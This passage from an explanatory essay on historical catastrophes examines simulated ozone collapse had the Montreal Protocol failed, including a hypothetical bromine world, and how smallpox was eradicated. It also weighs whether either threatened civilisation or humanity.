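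Air over the tropics slowly rises into the stratosphere, cooling as it expands. In the simulation, this air rises faster over time and so gets colder. Once it is below about −73 °C, the particle reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole begin over the tropics too. These reactions release chlorine that destroys ozone, so the air absorbs less sunlight and cools further. The cooling speeds up the reactions, which destroy more ozone.

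The collapse does not depend on this feedback. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, switched off the reactions of chlorine on particles in the tropics and found that the ozone there still collapsed, but five to ten years later than with them. By then there was enough chlorine to destroy the ozone without the particles.

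### How far to trust the simulations

Newman and colleagues list several weaknesses in their model. Its sea temperatures came from earlier climate simulations that left out the extra warming from the CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, so its oceans and lower atmosphere were too cool. It did not include the chemistry of the lower atmosphere, which strong ultraviolet light would have altered. It also used preset ground-level concentrations for each gas, whereas the faster circulation would have removed CFCs sooner by carrying them up to where sunlight destroys them.

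Garcia and colleagues addressed the first of these problems by using a model with a full ocean that responds to the warming. They assumed growth of 3.5 per cent a year from 1985, which produces about the same amount of chlorine by mid-century. Ozone again fell to around 100 Dobson units over most of the world, and the UV index in the tropics rose above 35. The simulated world also warmed by 2.5 °C between 2005 and 2070, compared with 1.5 °C in a simulation with the treaty.

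Two independently built models thus agree on what that much chlorine would do to the atmosphere. Both teams chose the growth rate themselves, so this agreement is not evidence of how much chlorine people would have released.

### Skin cancer and plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that, in the United States alone, the treaty prevents more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million deaths from it, and more than 45 million cases of cataract (cited in Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, 2021). The agency valued the benefits between 1990 and 2165 at about 4.2 trillion dollars. Spread evenly over those years, the deaths come to about 9,000 a year. Few environmental policies save so many lives, but losses on that scale would not threaten a country of more than 300 million people. The figures cannot be scaled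 up to the whole world by population, because dark skin gives much better protection against skin cancer.

Damage to plants could have been an even more serious result of ozone loss, since everybody depends on them for food. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) combined models of ozone, climate, plant growth and the carbon cycle. It estimates that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. Much of that carbon would be in the air instead, adding 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. The ozone-depleting gases would also warm the climate directly. *The beneficial climate impact of the Montreal Protocol through protecting plants*, a summary from Young's research centre, CEEDS, puts the total extra warming at 2.5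 °C by 2100, of which 1.7 °C comes from the gases themselves.

Young told the magazine Eos that by about 2100 the simulated plants were taking up only 15 per cent as much carbon as they would with the treaty. The carbon stored in living vegetation fell by a little over a quarter, from 340 to 245 billion tonnes, so the drop in uptake doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the plants had died.

All these figures depend on how badly ultraviolet light stunts plants, which is why the ranges are so wide. One version of the model assumes growth falls by 3 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in ultraviolet light. Most experiments have exposed plants to much smaller increases than the model predicts, so nobody knows whether that rule would hold at the predicted levels. Plants might adapt, or they might die once the damage passed some limit.

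### No treaty ever, or a treaty ten years later

In all these simulations, CFC production keeps growing for decades while the ozone layer disappears. Young doubted that this would have happened, saying in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* that he hoped "we never would have reached" the world he had simulated. Americans had already given up most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the British survey would have found the Antarctic hole in 1985 with or without a treaty. If the talks in Montreal had failed, governments would probably have tried again.

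Newman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the damage if governments had signed the protocol ten years later, in 1997. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere actually peaked in about 2002, some 15 years after the signing. If governments had signed in 1997 and tightened the limits just as quickly, the peak would have come in about 2012. Even with no controls at all, the simulation does not reach a 17 per cent loss until 2020, so the worst worldwide loss after a ten-year delay would probably have been smaller than that, compared with about 5 per cent in reality. A delay would have meant deeper polar holes, more skin cancer and a longer recovery, but the ozone layer would not have collapsed.

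Willi and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which governments acted as soon as Molina and Rowland gave their warning. If countries had begun replacing CFCs in 1975, using methods that were mostly available at the time, the peak in ozone-destroying chemicals would have been about 20 per cent lower over the mid-latitudes and 30 per cent lower over the poles. An Antarctic hole would still have formed, because of CFCs used before anyone knew of the danger. But levels of the chemicals would have returned to normal 20 to 25 years sooner, so the twelve-year wait delayed recovery by longer than the wait itself. That harm is still much smaller than losing two-thirds of the ozone layer.

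Garcia and colleagues ran another simulation in which emissions grow until 2057, when ozone over the tropics is collapsing, and then stop completely. Outside the polar regions, ozone in the lower stratosphere recovers in about five years, because much of the bromine and chlorine destroying it there comes from gases that soon break down, such as methyl bromide (a pesticide) and methyl chloroform (a solvent). The total amount of ozone over the equator recovers more slowly, from 150 Dobson units in 2057 to a little over 200 in 2070. The polar losses and most of the extra warming last much longer, because they come from longer-lived gases such as CFC-12.

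This picture of late action is optimistic, because no government can stop emissions overnight, and old refrigerators and insulating foam would have gone on leaking for decades. Even a five-year recovery could have been too slow to save many crops and ecosystems. Still, most of the world's ozone layer could have begun to recover soon after emissions stopped, which is not true of the warming from carbon dioxide.

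### Was it an existential risk?

The case for calling ozone depletion an existential risk rests mainly on food. By the 2060s, crops in the main farming regions would have grown under stronger sunlight than modern ecosystems have ever experienced, in a climate that was also warming faster. The plankton at the base of ocean food chains are also sensitive to ultraviolet light. Most of the change would have come within one generation, and Garcia and colleagues saw "little possibility of adaptation by the global ecosystem". If harvests had failed on several continents at once, famine could have killed far more than a tenth of humanity.

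Ten times as much chlorine in the atmosphere might also have had effects that the models missed. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, explains in *The Ozone Hole* (2004) that five separate conditions had to coincide to produce the hole, so it is not surprising that nobody predicted it.

Even so, extinction seems very unlikely. In the worst simulation, about a third of the ozone remained in 2065, partly because ultraviolet light that gets through the thinned upper layers makes new ozone lower down. Clothes, roofs and ordinary window glass block most of the harmful radiation, so people could have protected themselves and grown some food under cover. People already farm in the open on the high plains of Bolivia, where the summer UV index reaches about 20. Ozone loss could have caused extinction only by destroying the food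 supply of every community on Earth, including those that fish, store grain or farm under glass. None of the simulations models harvests or famine, so they are not evidence that ozone loss could have done this.

The damage would also have been gradual and visible. In Garcia and colleagues' simulation, almost everywhere north of 50° south still has at least 225 Dobson units of ozone in 2030, which is low but about what parts of the tropics have today. People would therefore have had more than forty years between the discovery of the ozone hole and the worldwide collapse. They would have known the cause for nearly all that time, and they had affordable substitutes for most uses of CFCs. Garcia and colleagues concede that societies respond inconsistently to slow environmental damage, but they expect that an "unarguably catastrophic" collapse would have brought quick action.

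The ozone loss that occurred was serious on the three-grade scale, and the loss expected from a ten-year delay in the treaty would have been serious too. If emissions had grown unchecked into the 2060s, the loss could well have been catastrophic, mainly through famine. It would have been existential only if people had failed to act for two generations and then failed either to feed even a small remnant of humanity or to rebuild afterwards. Bostrom was therefore right to class ozone thinning as endurable.

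When governments signed the protocol, most models predicted an ozone loss of only a few per cent. The governments did not know they were preventing a possible catastrophe, and the treaty proved far more valuable than they had reason to expect.

### What if industry had used bromine?

People had decades to act because chlorine destroys ozone fairly slowly. Newman and colleagues count each bromine atom as equal to 60 chlorine atoms in destroying ozone. Sunlight quickly breaks up the compounds that would otherwise keep bromine harmless, so a much larger share of bromine than of chlorine is free to attack ozone, even without polar clouds.

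In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) asked what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He answered that there would have been an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to find the cause. Since nobody before the 1970s had thought about what chlorine or bromine might do to the atmosphere, he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

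As a rough calculation, suppose industry had put half a part per billion of bromine into the stratosphere by 1975, which is less than the amount of human-made chlorine then in the air. If each bromine atom destroys 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, that is equivalent to 30 parts per billion of chlorine. Newman and colleagues' simulation reaches that level in 2050, when more than a third of the world's ozone has gone. The factor of 60 may not hold at such high concentrations, but even half that factor would have meant an enormous loss.

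Bromine refrigerants were technically possible. Halon-1301, a bromine compound used in fire extinguishers, also works as a refrigerant and lasts about 65 years in the atmosphere. But bromine is far scarcer than chlorine and costs more, so industry had a strong reason to prefer chlorine. Crutzen shows that the bromine world would have been terrible, but not that it nearly came about. Worryingly, only bromine's higher price protected the ozone layer. Nobody chose chlorine because it was safer for the atmosphere, and no regulator would have objected to bromine if it had been cheaper.

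Crutzen's claim that scientists would have been too late is also questionable. Ground stations around the world had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, so they would have detected the loss of a third of it. Explaining the loss would have been harder. Scientists took about two years to work out the main causes of the Antarctic hole, but they could draw on more than a decade of research on chlorine. In 1970 they knew so little about the stratosphere that some called it the "ignorosphere", as Crutzen recalls in *The Background of an Ozone Researcher*. They might have needed several more years to identify bromine as the cause. If industry had been using a gas as durable as halon-1301, much of the damage would have lasted for decades after a ban.

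Luck played a smaller part in the discovery that CFCs were dangerous. Governments were paying for research on the stratosphere in the early 1970s because of plans for fleets of supersonic airliners, and without that research the warning might have come later. But several people were already close to the answer. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, calculated that chlorine could destroy a great deal of ozone, though they knew of no large source of chlorine. Crutzen was looking for a human-made source in early 1974 when Molina and Rowland sent him their paper. If Molina and Rowland had not linked CFCs to ozone loss, somebody else probably would have within a few years. A delay of that length would have been tolerable with chlorine, but might have been too long if industry had used bromine compounds instead.

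## How was smallpox eradicated?

Smallpox had been killing people for centuries before it was eradicated, whereas scientists warned about CFCs before the gases had done much visible harm. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected people against smallpox. By the 1950s vaccination had stopped the disease from circulating in industrialised countries. In 1967 it still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, mostly in Asia and Africa, and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them, but within eleven years it had been eliminated worldwide.

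The standard account is the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and colleagues. It is detailed and often critical of the WHO, but its authors were judging their own work, since they had helped to run the programme or to certify its success.

### An unusually easy target

Smallpox infected only people, so it could not return from an animal host, as yellow fever can return from monkeys after a city has got rid of it. Survivors were immune, usually for life, and did not go on carrying the virus. Anyone who could pass it on had a rash that villagers recognised as easily as doctors did, so health workers could find cases without a laboratory. Smallpox also spread slowly, with about two weeks between one case and the next, and patients mostly infected the people who lived with them or nursed them.

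The vaccine was just as convenient. One dose protected people for years. Liquid vaccine soon spoiled in the heat, but by the 1950s manufacturers could freeze-dry it into a powder that kept for weeks in the tropics without a refrigerator. In 1968 the programme began sending out the bifurcated needle, which has two prongs that hold a drop of vaccine between them. Vaccinators dipped it in the vaccine and jabbed the skin about 15 times. This method used about a quarter as much vaccine as older ones, and almost anybody could learn it in a few minutes. In Africa one person could vaccinate 500 people a day.

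### A Soviet proposal and a narrow vote

The WHO's first director-general proposed eradicating smallpox in 1953, but two years later the member states rejected the idea as unrealistic. The Soviet Union, which had withdrawn from the WHO's work in 1948, took no part in that debate. In 1958, soon after the country returned, its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradication again. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox from circulating at home in 1936, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing it back. Zhdanov argued that every country free of the disease was paying heavily to vaccinate its people against imported cases, and that smallpox could be eradicated within ten years. The member states agreed unanimously in 1959.

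The WHO's member states gave its early eradication programme little money. The WHO estimated that vaccinating everybody in the affected countries would cost about $98 million, but it budgeted less than $200,000 for 1960. Until 1966, it never had more than about six doctors working on smallpox worldwide. National governments achieved more than the WHO realised. For example, China, which was not then a WHO member, stopped transmission in about 1961, but a WHO team did not confirm this until 1978. Some historians think the official history gives too little credit to this early work.

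American support came partly by chance, according to Fenner and colleagues. The United States was paying for measles vaccination in West Africa. Henderson, then at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), thought this made little sense because the countries could not afford to continue when the aid stopped, whereas eradicating smallpox from the region might be permanent. President Lyndon Johnson also wanted an initiative to mark the United Nations' International Cooperation Year. In November 1965 his government offered to help 18 (later 20) countries in western and central Africa control measles and eradicate smallpox.

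In May 1966 the WHO asked its members for 2.4 million dollars for the first year of an intensified smallpox programme. Many of the richer countries objected to the increase in the WHO's total budget. France, with Soviet support, wanted to spend about 1 million dollars on smallpox, and the United States suggested 1.4 million. The Soviet Union and the United States, the two countries that did most to eradicate smallpox, therefore both argued for spending less on it. The French and American proposals failed, and the full budget then passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

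Both superpowers were generous once the programme had its budget. The Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year and kept donating throughout the campaign. The United States paid for the African programme, and Henderson moved to Geneva to run the global one. He later recalled that the WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, expected the programme to fail and wanted an American in charge to take the blame. The Cold War did little to prevent this cooperation, probably because neither side had to give up anything of military value or rely much on trust, since the WHO could test Soviet vaccine in a laboratory.

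### The arithmetic of herd immunity

The programme first relied on vaccinating almost everybody. The reasoning behind this is simple, and Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, give the standard formula. Let R be the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune, and let p be the share of people who are immune. If immune people are spread evenly through the population, each patient infects R × (1 − p) others. The disease dies out if this number stays below one:

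R × (1 − p) < 1, so p > 1 − 1/R

The right-hand side is the herd-immunity threshold. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* in 2001 that R for smallpox was between 3.5 and 6. If R was 5, the threshold was 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent. Measles spreads much more easily. *Challenges to global measles eradication* (Davis and Mbabazi, 2017) puts its R at 9 to 18, which gives a threshold of 89 to 94 per cent.

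The WHO's target was also 80 per cent, but only by coincidence. Fenner and colleagues admit that the figure had no epidemiological basis and was what a well-run campaign seemed able to achieve. In 1964 a WHO committee raised the target to 100 per cent because smallpox persisted in parts of India that had recorded more than 80 per cent coverage. In fact, Indian vaccinators had often vaccinated the same people repeatedly, used vaccine that did not work, or invented the numbers.

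Even accurate vaccination figures could be misleading. In the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, an independent survey found that a campaign had successfully vaccinated 88 per cent of the people. Soon afterwards the city had an outbreak of 33 cases (Lane, 2006, *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*). Most of the patients belonged to a church whose members refused vaccination. The formula assumes that immune people are evenly spread, but these families lived and worshipped together, so the virus could still pass among them.

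The formula also treats R as fixed. Surveillance and containment, which means finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it, reduces the number of people each patient infects. Suppose it prevents a share c of the infections that would otherwise occur. The condition becomes:

R × (1 − p) × (1 − c) < 1

If R is 5 and half the population is immune, each patient would infect 2.5 others. If containment prevents just over 60 per cent of those infections, the disease will die out even though coverage is far below 80 per cent.

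Finding and vaccinating the contacts of each smallpox patient was a realistic goal. Patients were too ill to travel much by the time they became infectious, so they usually infected only a few people, whom health workers could identify. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. If a vaccinated contact fell ill anyway, the team had about two weeks to find the next group of contacts. The method does not work well for measles, because people can spread it before they have a rash and the virus can stay in the air in a room for hours after a patient has left.

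### Eastern Nigeria, 1966–1967

A shortage of vaccine led the programme to discover how well containment worked. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor with the CDC, was training staff in eastern Nigeria when a missionary told him of a suspected outbreak. Foege recalls in Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles* that he reached the place on 4 December. He confirmed that it was smallpox, and then learned that he would get no more supplies.

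Missionaries in the area spoke to one another by radio at seven every evening. Foege gave each of them a district to search, and they sent runners to every village. By the next evening he knew where the cases were. His team vaccinated people in the infected villages first. They used the rest of the vaccine in three places that the virus seemed likely to reach next, judging by where people went to market and where they had relatives.

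The first outbreak stopped after four weeks and 19 cases. Two others nearby, of 14 and 5 cases, stopped within three weeks. The Lasker Foundation's *William Foege*, a profile written for a prize he won in 2001, reports that only 7 to 8 per cent of people were vaccinated, although it also reports that the first outbreak stopped after two weeks, not four.

The health ministry then let the team concentrate on finding and containing outbreaks throughout eastern Nigeria. Transmission there had apparently stopped by the end of June 1967, just after the region declared independence as Biafra. The programme had vaccinated 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6 per cent.

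If those people had been the only immune ones and R had been 5, containment would have had to prevent nearly 80 per cent of infections. The real task was easier because many other people were immune from earlier vaccination or illness, and most of the region had only occasional outbreaks that spread from the north. The team also held mass vaccination campaigns in the worst-affected areas, including the last one, around the city of Enugu. Eastern Nigeria shows that smallpox could disappear when most people had not been vaccinated recently, but it does not show that containment alone could have eliminated the disease.

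In 1968 Foege persuaded nearly all the other countries in the American programme to give priority to outbreaks. Reported cases rose briefly as teams found more of them, then fell fast. The last known case in western and central Africa occurred in May 1970. Lane notes that Mali eliminated smallpox with barely 51 per cent of its people vaccinated. But mass vaccination continued across the region even faster than before, so it is hard to say how much each method contributed to the success.

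### India, 1962–1975

India's national mass vaccination campaign of 1962 employed more than 13,000 people, who were supposed to list everybody in every village and vaccinate at least 80 per cent of them. The pilot projects had reached only 52 per cent, but the government went ahead without evaluating them, according to *India and the Himalayan Area*, a chapter of the official history. In 1967, five years after the campaign began, India still had nearly two-thirds of the world's reported cases.

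India's campaign struggled partly because officials measured success by the number of vaccinations. Supervisors treated a case of smallpox as evidence that local staff had failed, so clinics had good reason to hide cases. In 1973 the Indian government and the WHO began sending more than 100,000 health workers to search for cases village by village across the country. Each search took seven to ten days, and workers repeated it every month in the worst areas.

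India recorded 188,003 smallpox cases in 1974, more than in any year for nearly two decades, and over two-thirds were in the northern state of Bihar. Mahendra Dutta, an Indian official in the campaign, recalled in an interview for the oral-history archive Global Health Chronicles that one search in May found more than 8,500 new outbreaks and 11,000 cases. Better searching explained much of the increase, but the disease was also spreading. Migrant workers from the steel city of Jamshedpur alone carried it to 11 Indian states and Nepal, causing about 300 outbreaks.

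Bihar's health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. At a meeting in June, an Indian doctor pointed out that when a house in his village caught fire, people put water on that house and not on every house in the village. The minister gave the searchers one more month. Money was also running out, and most governments the WHO approached were not interested. Sweden agreed to help because another of its aid projects in India had fallen through, and eventually gave $10 million. The monsoon slowed the spread of the disease while hundreds of new staff joined the containment teams. India had its last case in May 1975, less than two years after planning the searches.

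Earlier vaccination made containment easier. Fenner and colleagues report that more than three-quarters of people in India, Pakistan and Indonesia were already at least partly immune when the intensified programme began. If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, then with 75 per cent immune, each would infect 1.25 on average. Containment would then have to prevent only a little over a fifth of those infections for cases to decline. It would have to prevent many more in places with less immunity. Mass vaccination had brought India close to the threshold at which cases decline, and the searches dealt with the outbreaks that remained.

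### The last case

Ethiopia was the last country where smallpox had never stopped circulating. It had the milder form, variola minor. People in the highlands did not fear it, and many refused the vaccine. Teams with helicopters and local volunteers contained the last outbreak there in August 1976, but refugees from the fighting in the Ogaden desert had carried the virus into Somalia. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, developed the rash on 26 October 1977. He recovered, and nobody has caught smallpox naturally since.

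Governments would not stop vaccinating unless they believed that smallpox was gone. Each country where it had recently circulated therefore had to keep searching for cases until at least two years after the last known one, and an independent international commission then examined the evidence. In May 1980, the WHO's member states accepted the conclusion that smallpox had been eradicated, though some laboratories kept stocks of the virus.

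### Vaccination by force

The campaign sometimes used coercion, especially in South Asia. During the Jamshedpur epidemic, officials barricaded the main roads and let nobody through without vaccination. In Bangladesh, the programme posted guards at patients' houses. The historian Paul Greenough collected harsher cases in a 1995 article. Stanley Music, an American doctor who worked in Bangladesh, described teams pulling women and children out from under beds and chasing people who ran away. In India, a team broke into the home of a tribal leader at night, after he had refused vaccination on religious grounds, and held the family down to vaccinate them.

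Fenner and colleagues defend coercion as occasionally necessary. They cite refugee camps that required vaccination before giving people food, police officers whose presence discouraged resistance, and a religious group in Botswana that accepted the vaccine only when the government threatened to expel it. The moral argument is that refusing vaccination endangered other people too. The Indian form of smallpox killed at least one patient in five, and a single missed contact could start another epidemic. If eradication succeeded, nobody would need the vaccine again.

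This argument is strongest for people who had just been exposed to smallpox, since the vaccine could save their own lives as well as protect their neighbours. It is weaker for everybody else, and it depends on force working, which the official history gives reasons to doubt was usually the case. When India fined people for refusing vaccination, the cases dragged on in court and compliance hardly changed. Forcing patients into hospital led families to hide them, which was particularly harmful because the strategy depended on finding every case. In West Africa the programme did better by isolating patients at home and vaccinating the relatives who cared for them. Greenough adds that resentment of coercion may make the next vaccination campaign harder. Nobody knows how many people the programme vaccinated by force, or whether smallpox would have survived if it had not used force.

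### Why such a cheap programme was short of money

From 1967 to 1979 the programme cost about 300 million dollars. The countries where smallpox was endemic paid roughly 200 million, and international donors paid 98 million. *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of Fenner and colleagues' history, estimates that smallpox cost the world more than 1,350 million dollars in 1967 alone. The programme cost less than the disease did in three months of that year. Most of the 1,350 million is a rough estimate of the income that people who died would have produced, but the savings from ending vaccination are much more certain. The United States no longer had smallpox in 1968, but it spent about 150 million dollars that year on protecting itself from the disease, and the vaccine killed nine Americans.

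The economist Scott Barrett calculates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the cost. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) also argues that free riding, in which countries enjoy a benefit and leave others to pay for it, should not have been a problem. The United States, for instance, was spending more each year on protection against smallpox than the programme received from all its donors in thirteen years, so it would have gained even if it had paid the entire international bill alone. Yet the programme was always short of money, and Barrett concludes that it "very nearly failed".

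One explanation is that a country willing to pay alone may still wait to see whether another will. David Leon makes this point in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, and adds that no strong lobby in the rich countries was pressing for eradication. The structure of governments made things worse, because health ministries sent the delegates who voted for eradication but separate aid agencies usually controlled the money. Officials planned three to five years ahead and tended to lose interest after about six. Governments also get less credit for preventing a disease than for treating it, because few people notice a disease they did not catch.

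Many experts did not believe that eradication was possible. The WHO had been trying to eradicate malaria since 1955 and was failing (Healio, *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication*, 2013), which made donors wary of another such campaign. The expected return was therefore much lower in 1966 than it looks now. But even a one in ten chance of success would have justified the cost if Barrett's ratio is roughly right.

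### Malaria, polio and Guinea worm

The WHO's member states have also tried to eradicate malaria, polio and Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water. None had been eradicated by 2026.

| Disease | Can it hide? | Main tools | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Hardly: infectious patients had a rash, and no animals carried it | One dose of a heat-stable vaccine | Eradicated |
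| Polio | Yes: about one infection in 200 causes paralysis | Several doses of vaccine, which must stay cold | Wild virus remains in Afghanistan and Pakistan |
| Guinea worm | Yes: symptoms take about a year, and dogs can carry it | Clean water, filters and health education | 15 human cases in 2024 |
| Malaria | Yes: many carriers have no symptoms, and mosquitoes spread it | Drugs, bed nets, insecticides and, recently, vaccines | About 600,000 deaths a year |

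The first malaria campaign relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, and the parasite to drugs. Klepac and colleagues also blame the campaign for imposing the same plan on very different places and doing little research. In 1969 the WHO's members gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in the near future. By contrast, the smallpox programme could change its methods when they failed, and the virus could not evolve resistance to the vaccine.

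Polio is more like smallpox, since it has no animal host and vaccines prevent it. But health workers see only a small fraction of infections, so they cannot just vaccinate around each patient, and the virus can spread for a long time before anybody is paralysed. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also regain the ability to cause paralysis as it passes between people. Governments launched the eradication campaign in 1988 and meant to finish by 2000. By 2013 it had cost more than 9 billion dollars, about thirty times as much as the smallpox campaign, without adjusting for inflation. Even so, cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99 per cent, and two of its three types have been eradicated.

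The campaign against Guinea worm has nearly eliminated human cases without a vaccine or a cure. Cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 542 in 2012, mainly because villagers filtered their drinking water and kept infected people out of ponds. Then researchers found that the worm was also spreading in dogs. Several hundred infected animals are now found in a typical year, so ending human cases may not be enough to end the disease.

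Smallpox was easier to eradicate than the other diseases considered for eradication, yet Fenner and colleagues write that success was uncertain even in the programme's final months. In several countries, success depended on lucky political developments, and resources were barely adequate. They doubted that a campaign against a technically harder disease would succeed with no more support than the smallpox programme had received.

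## Was smallpox a threat to civilisation, and is the danger over?

Doctors and historians usually say that variola major, the severe form of smallpox, killed 20 to 30 per cent of the people who caught it, and that variola minor killed about 1 per cent. In *What is the case fatality rate of smallpox?*, Schneider and Davenport (2025) argue that no single figure is right for the severe form.

They began with Sweden between 1776 and 1800, before vaccination, when a Swede's lifetime chance of dying of smallpox was about 6.9 per cent. Only about one victim in twenty was aged ten or over. Nearly all adults must therefore have been immune, because they had caught smallpox as children and survived. The share of people who die of a disease is the share who catch it multiplied by the share of patients who die:

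0.069 = share who catch it × share of patients who die

If 30 per cent of patients had died, only 23 per cent of Swedes would ever have caught smallpox, and most adults would still have been at risk. A fatality rate of 8 to 10 per cent fits the records much better. At 8 per cent, about 86 per cent of people would have caught the disease, and the rest would have died of something else first.

Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox circulating, so the disease died out there and came back every 15 to 30 years. In 1707 it arrived in the clothes of a man who had died at sea, and within two years it had killed about 26 per cent of the population. Nobody under 35 had lived through an earlier epidemic. Schneider and Davenport estimate that 40 to 53 per cent of patients died, a range they raise slightly in a later summary, *How deadly was smallpox?* Whole households fell ill at once, leaving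 nobody to fetch water, cook or nurse the children. An unusually dangerous strain may also have contributed, although smallpox does not seem to have been especially deadly in Copenhagen, where the epidemic came from.

A death rate of three in ten describes bad outbreaks better than smallpox in general. Many twentieth-century estimates came from hospitals, which tended to see the worst cases. In 1972–73, 51 per cent of smallpox patients at a hospital in Dacca, Bangladesh, died, compared with 21 per cent of those in a nearby rural area.

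### Where the figure of 300 million comes from

The usual estimate that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century comes from Henderson. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Smallpox--the Death of a Disease* (2009), he called it conservative but did not explain how he and his colleagues had calculated it. According to Our World in Data's *Smallpox*, he also wrote that the disease killed at least half a billion people in its last hundred years.

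Reported cases allow a rough check of Henderson's figure. Governments reported 11.6 million cases between 1920 and 1978 (Our World in Data, *Why are there differences between reported and estimated cases of smallpox?*, 2018), and the WHO's official history estimates that such reports covered only 1 to 2 per cent of the true number. That would mean roughly 600 million to 1.2 billion cases. If a fifth of patients died, smallpox killed 120 to 230 million people in those years; if three in ten died, it killed 170 to 350 million. The calculation is crude, because reporting was much better in rich countries, and it leaves out the years before 1920. Henderson's figure is plausible, but the true number could easily be 100 million higher or lower.

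Meanwhile the world's population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to more than 4 billion in 1977. Three hundred million deaths over that period is an average of about 4 million a year, or roughly one person in 600 at the 1950 population. Most victims were young children, so smallpox caused enormous grief without killing many of the adults who grew food and ran governments.

Twentieth-century smallpox rates as a catastrophe on the three-grade scale if its deaths are added up over the years, but it did not threaten civilisation. The total death toll equals more than a tenth of the people alive in 1950. Those deaths were spread over three generations, however, and they did not come close to stopping the world's institutions from working in any year.

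### The Americas after 1518

Smallpox helped to destroy whole societies in the Americas. It reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in late 1518 and Mexico in 1520, where it killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of his capital's population while they were at war with the Spanish. Researchers have found smallpox DNA in the remains of two people buried in Chile, which links the virus's arrival there to European colonisation (Gavi, *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?*, 2026). The native population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90 per cent in the century after smallpox arrived, though estimates of its size in 1492 range from about 10 million to more than 100 million.

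Historians disagree about how much of this decline smallpox caused. Small (2011), in a book review titled *Smallpox*, attributes the loss of more than 80 per cent of the native population to the disease, but gives no source. A figure that high more often describes the decline from all causes. Measles, typhus, influenza, war, enslavement and hunger also killed great numbers of people. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci argues that on Hispaniola forced labour and displacement had destroyed most of the native population before smallpox arrived.

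They also disagree about why the disease was so deadly there. According to the "virgin soil" theory, which the historian Alfred Crosby popularised in 1976, so many native Americans died because they had never been exposed to the virus. Some versions add that they had inherited weaker defences against it. Schneider and Davenport reply that nearly half of Iceland's patients died too, although Icelanders were of European descent and had suffered regular epidemics for centuries. Mass death can therefore occur without inherited weakness, though the Icelandic case does not rule out that it contributed in the Americas. In both Iceland in 1707 and Mexico in 1520, adults and children fell ill together, so ordinary care broke down.

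Iceland's epidemic also suggests how much the conquest mattered in the Americas. Smallpox killed 26 per cent of Icelanders and other causes killed nearly 11 per cent during the epidemic, so the island lost more than a third of its people, but its society survived. In the Americas, people faced invasion and forced labour during the epidemics, and new diseases kept arriving before the population could recover. Huggel and colleagues ask whose existence is at stake in climate change, and the same question applies to smallpox. It helped to end the Aztecs' way of life without endangering humanity as a whole.

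### Why smallpox could not have ended humanity

If smallpox had infected nine-tenths of the world's population and killed 53 per cent of those infected, the highest rate that Schneider and Davenport first estimated for Iceland, about half of humanity would have survived. Nearly all of those who recovered would have been immune for life. The epidemic would have been worse than the Black Death, and many governments and food supplies might have collapsed, but it would have been an existential catastrophe only if the survivors had failed to rebuild.

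The virus also depends on an unbroken chain of human patients. *Potential sources for a return of smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, notes that it could not persist in isolated populations of fewer than 200,000 people. In a small community it soon infects or kills everybody it can reach, and then dies out. Epidemiologists investigated thousands of outbreaks during the eradication campaign and never traced one to an animal, so the virus had no host other than humans.

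To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to kill almost everyone it infected and reach almost every remote community before people could isolate themselves or produce a vaccine. No known human disease has done anything like this. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* accepts that even biological weapons may be extremely unlikely to cause extinction. It still estimates that reducing the risk would be very good value, at between ten cents and some tens of dollars per year of life saved. Like Bostrom's calculation, this estimate counts the lives of all future generations.

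### The Birmingham outbreak of 1978

Some experts wanted eradication to mean the extinction of the virus, but the WHO's definition required only an end to the illness, and laboratories kept their samples.

Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox there in the summer of 1978, less than a year after the last natural case. The school had a laboratory that worked on the virus. She died on 11 September and is the last person known to have died of smallpox. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* records that her mother caught it from her and survived.

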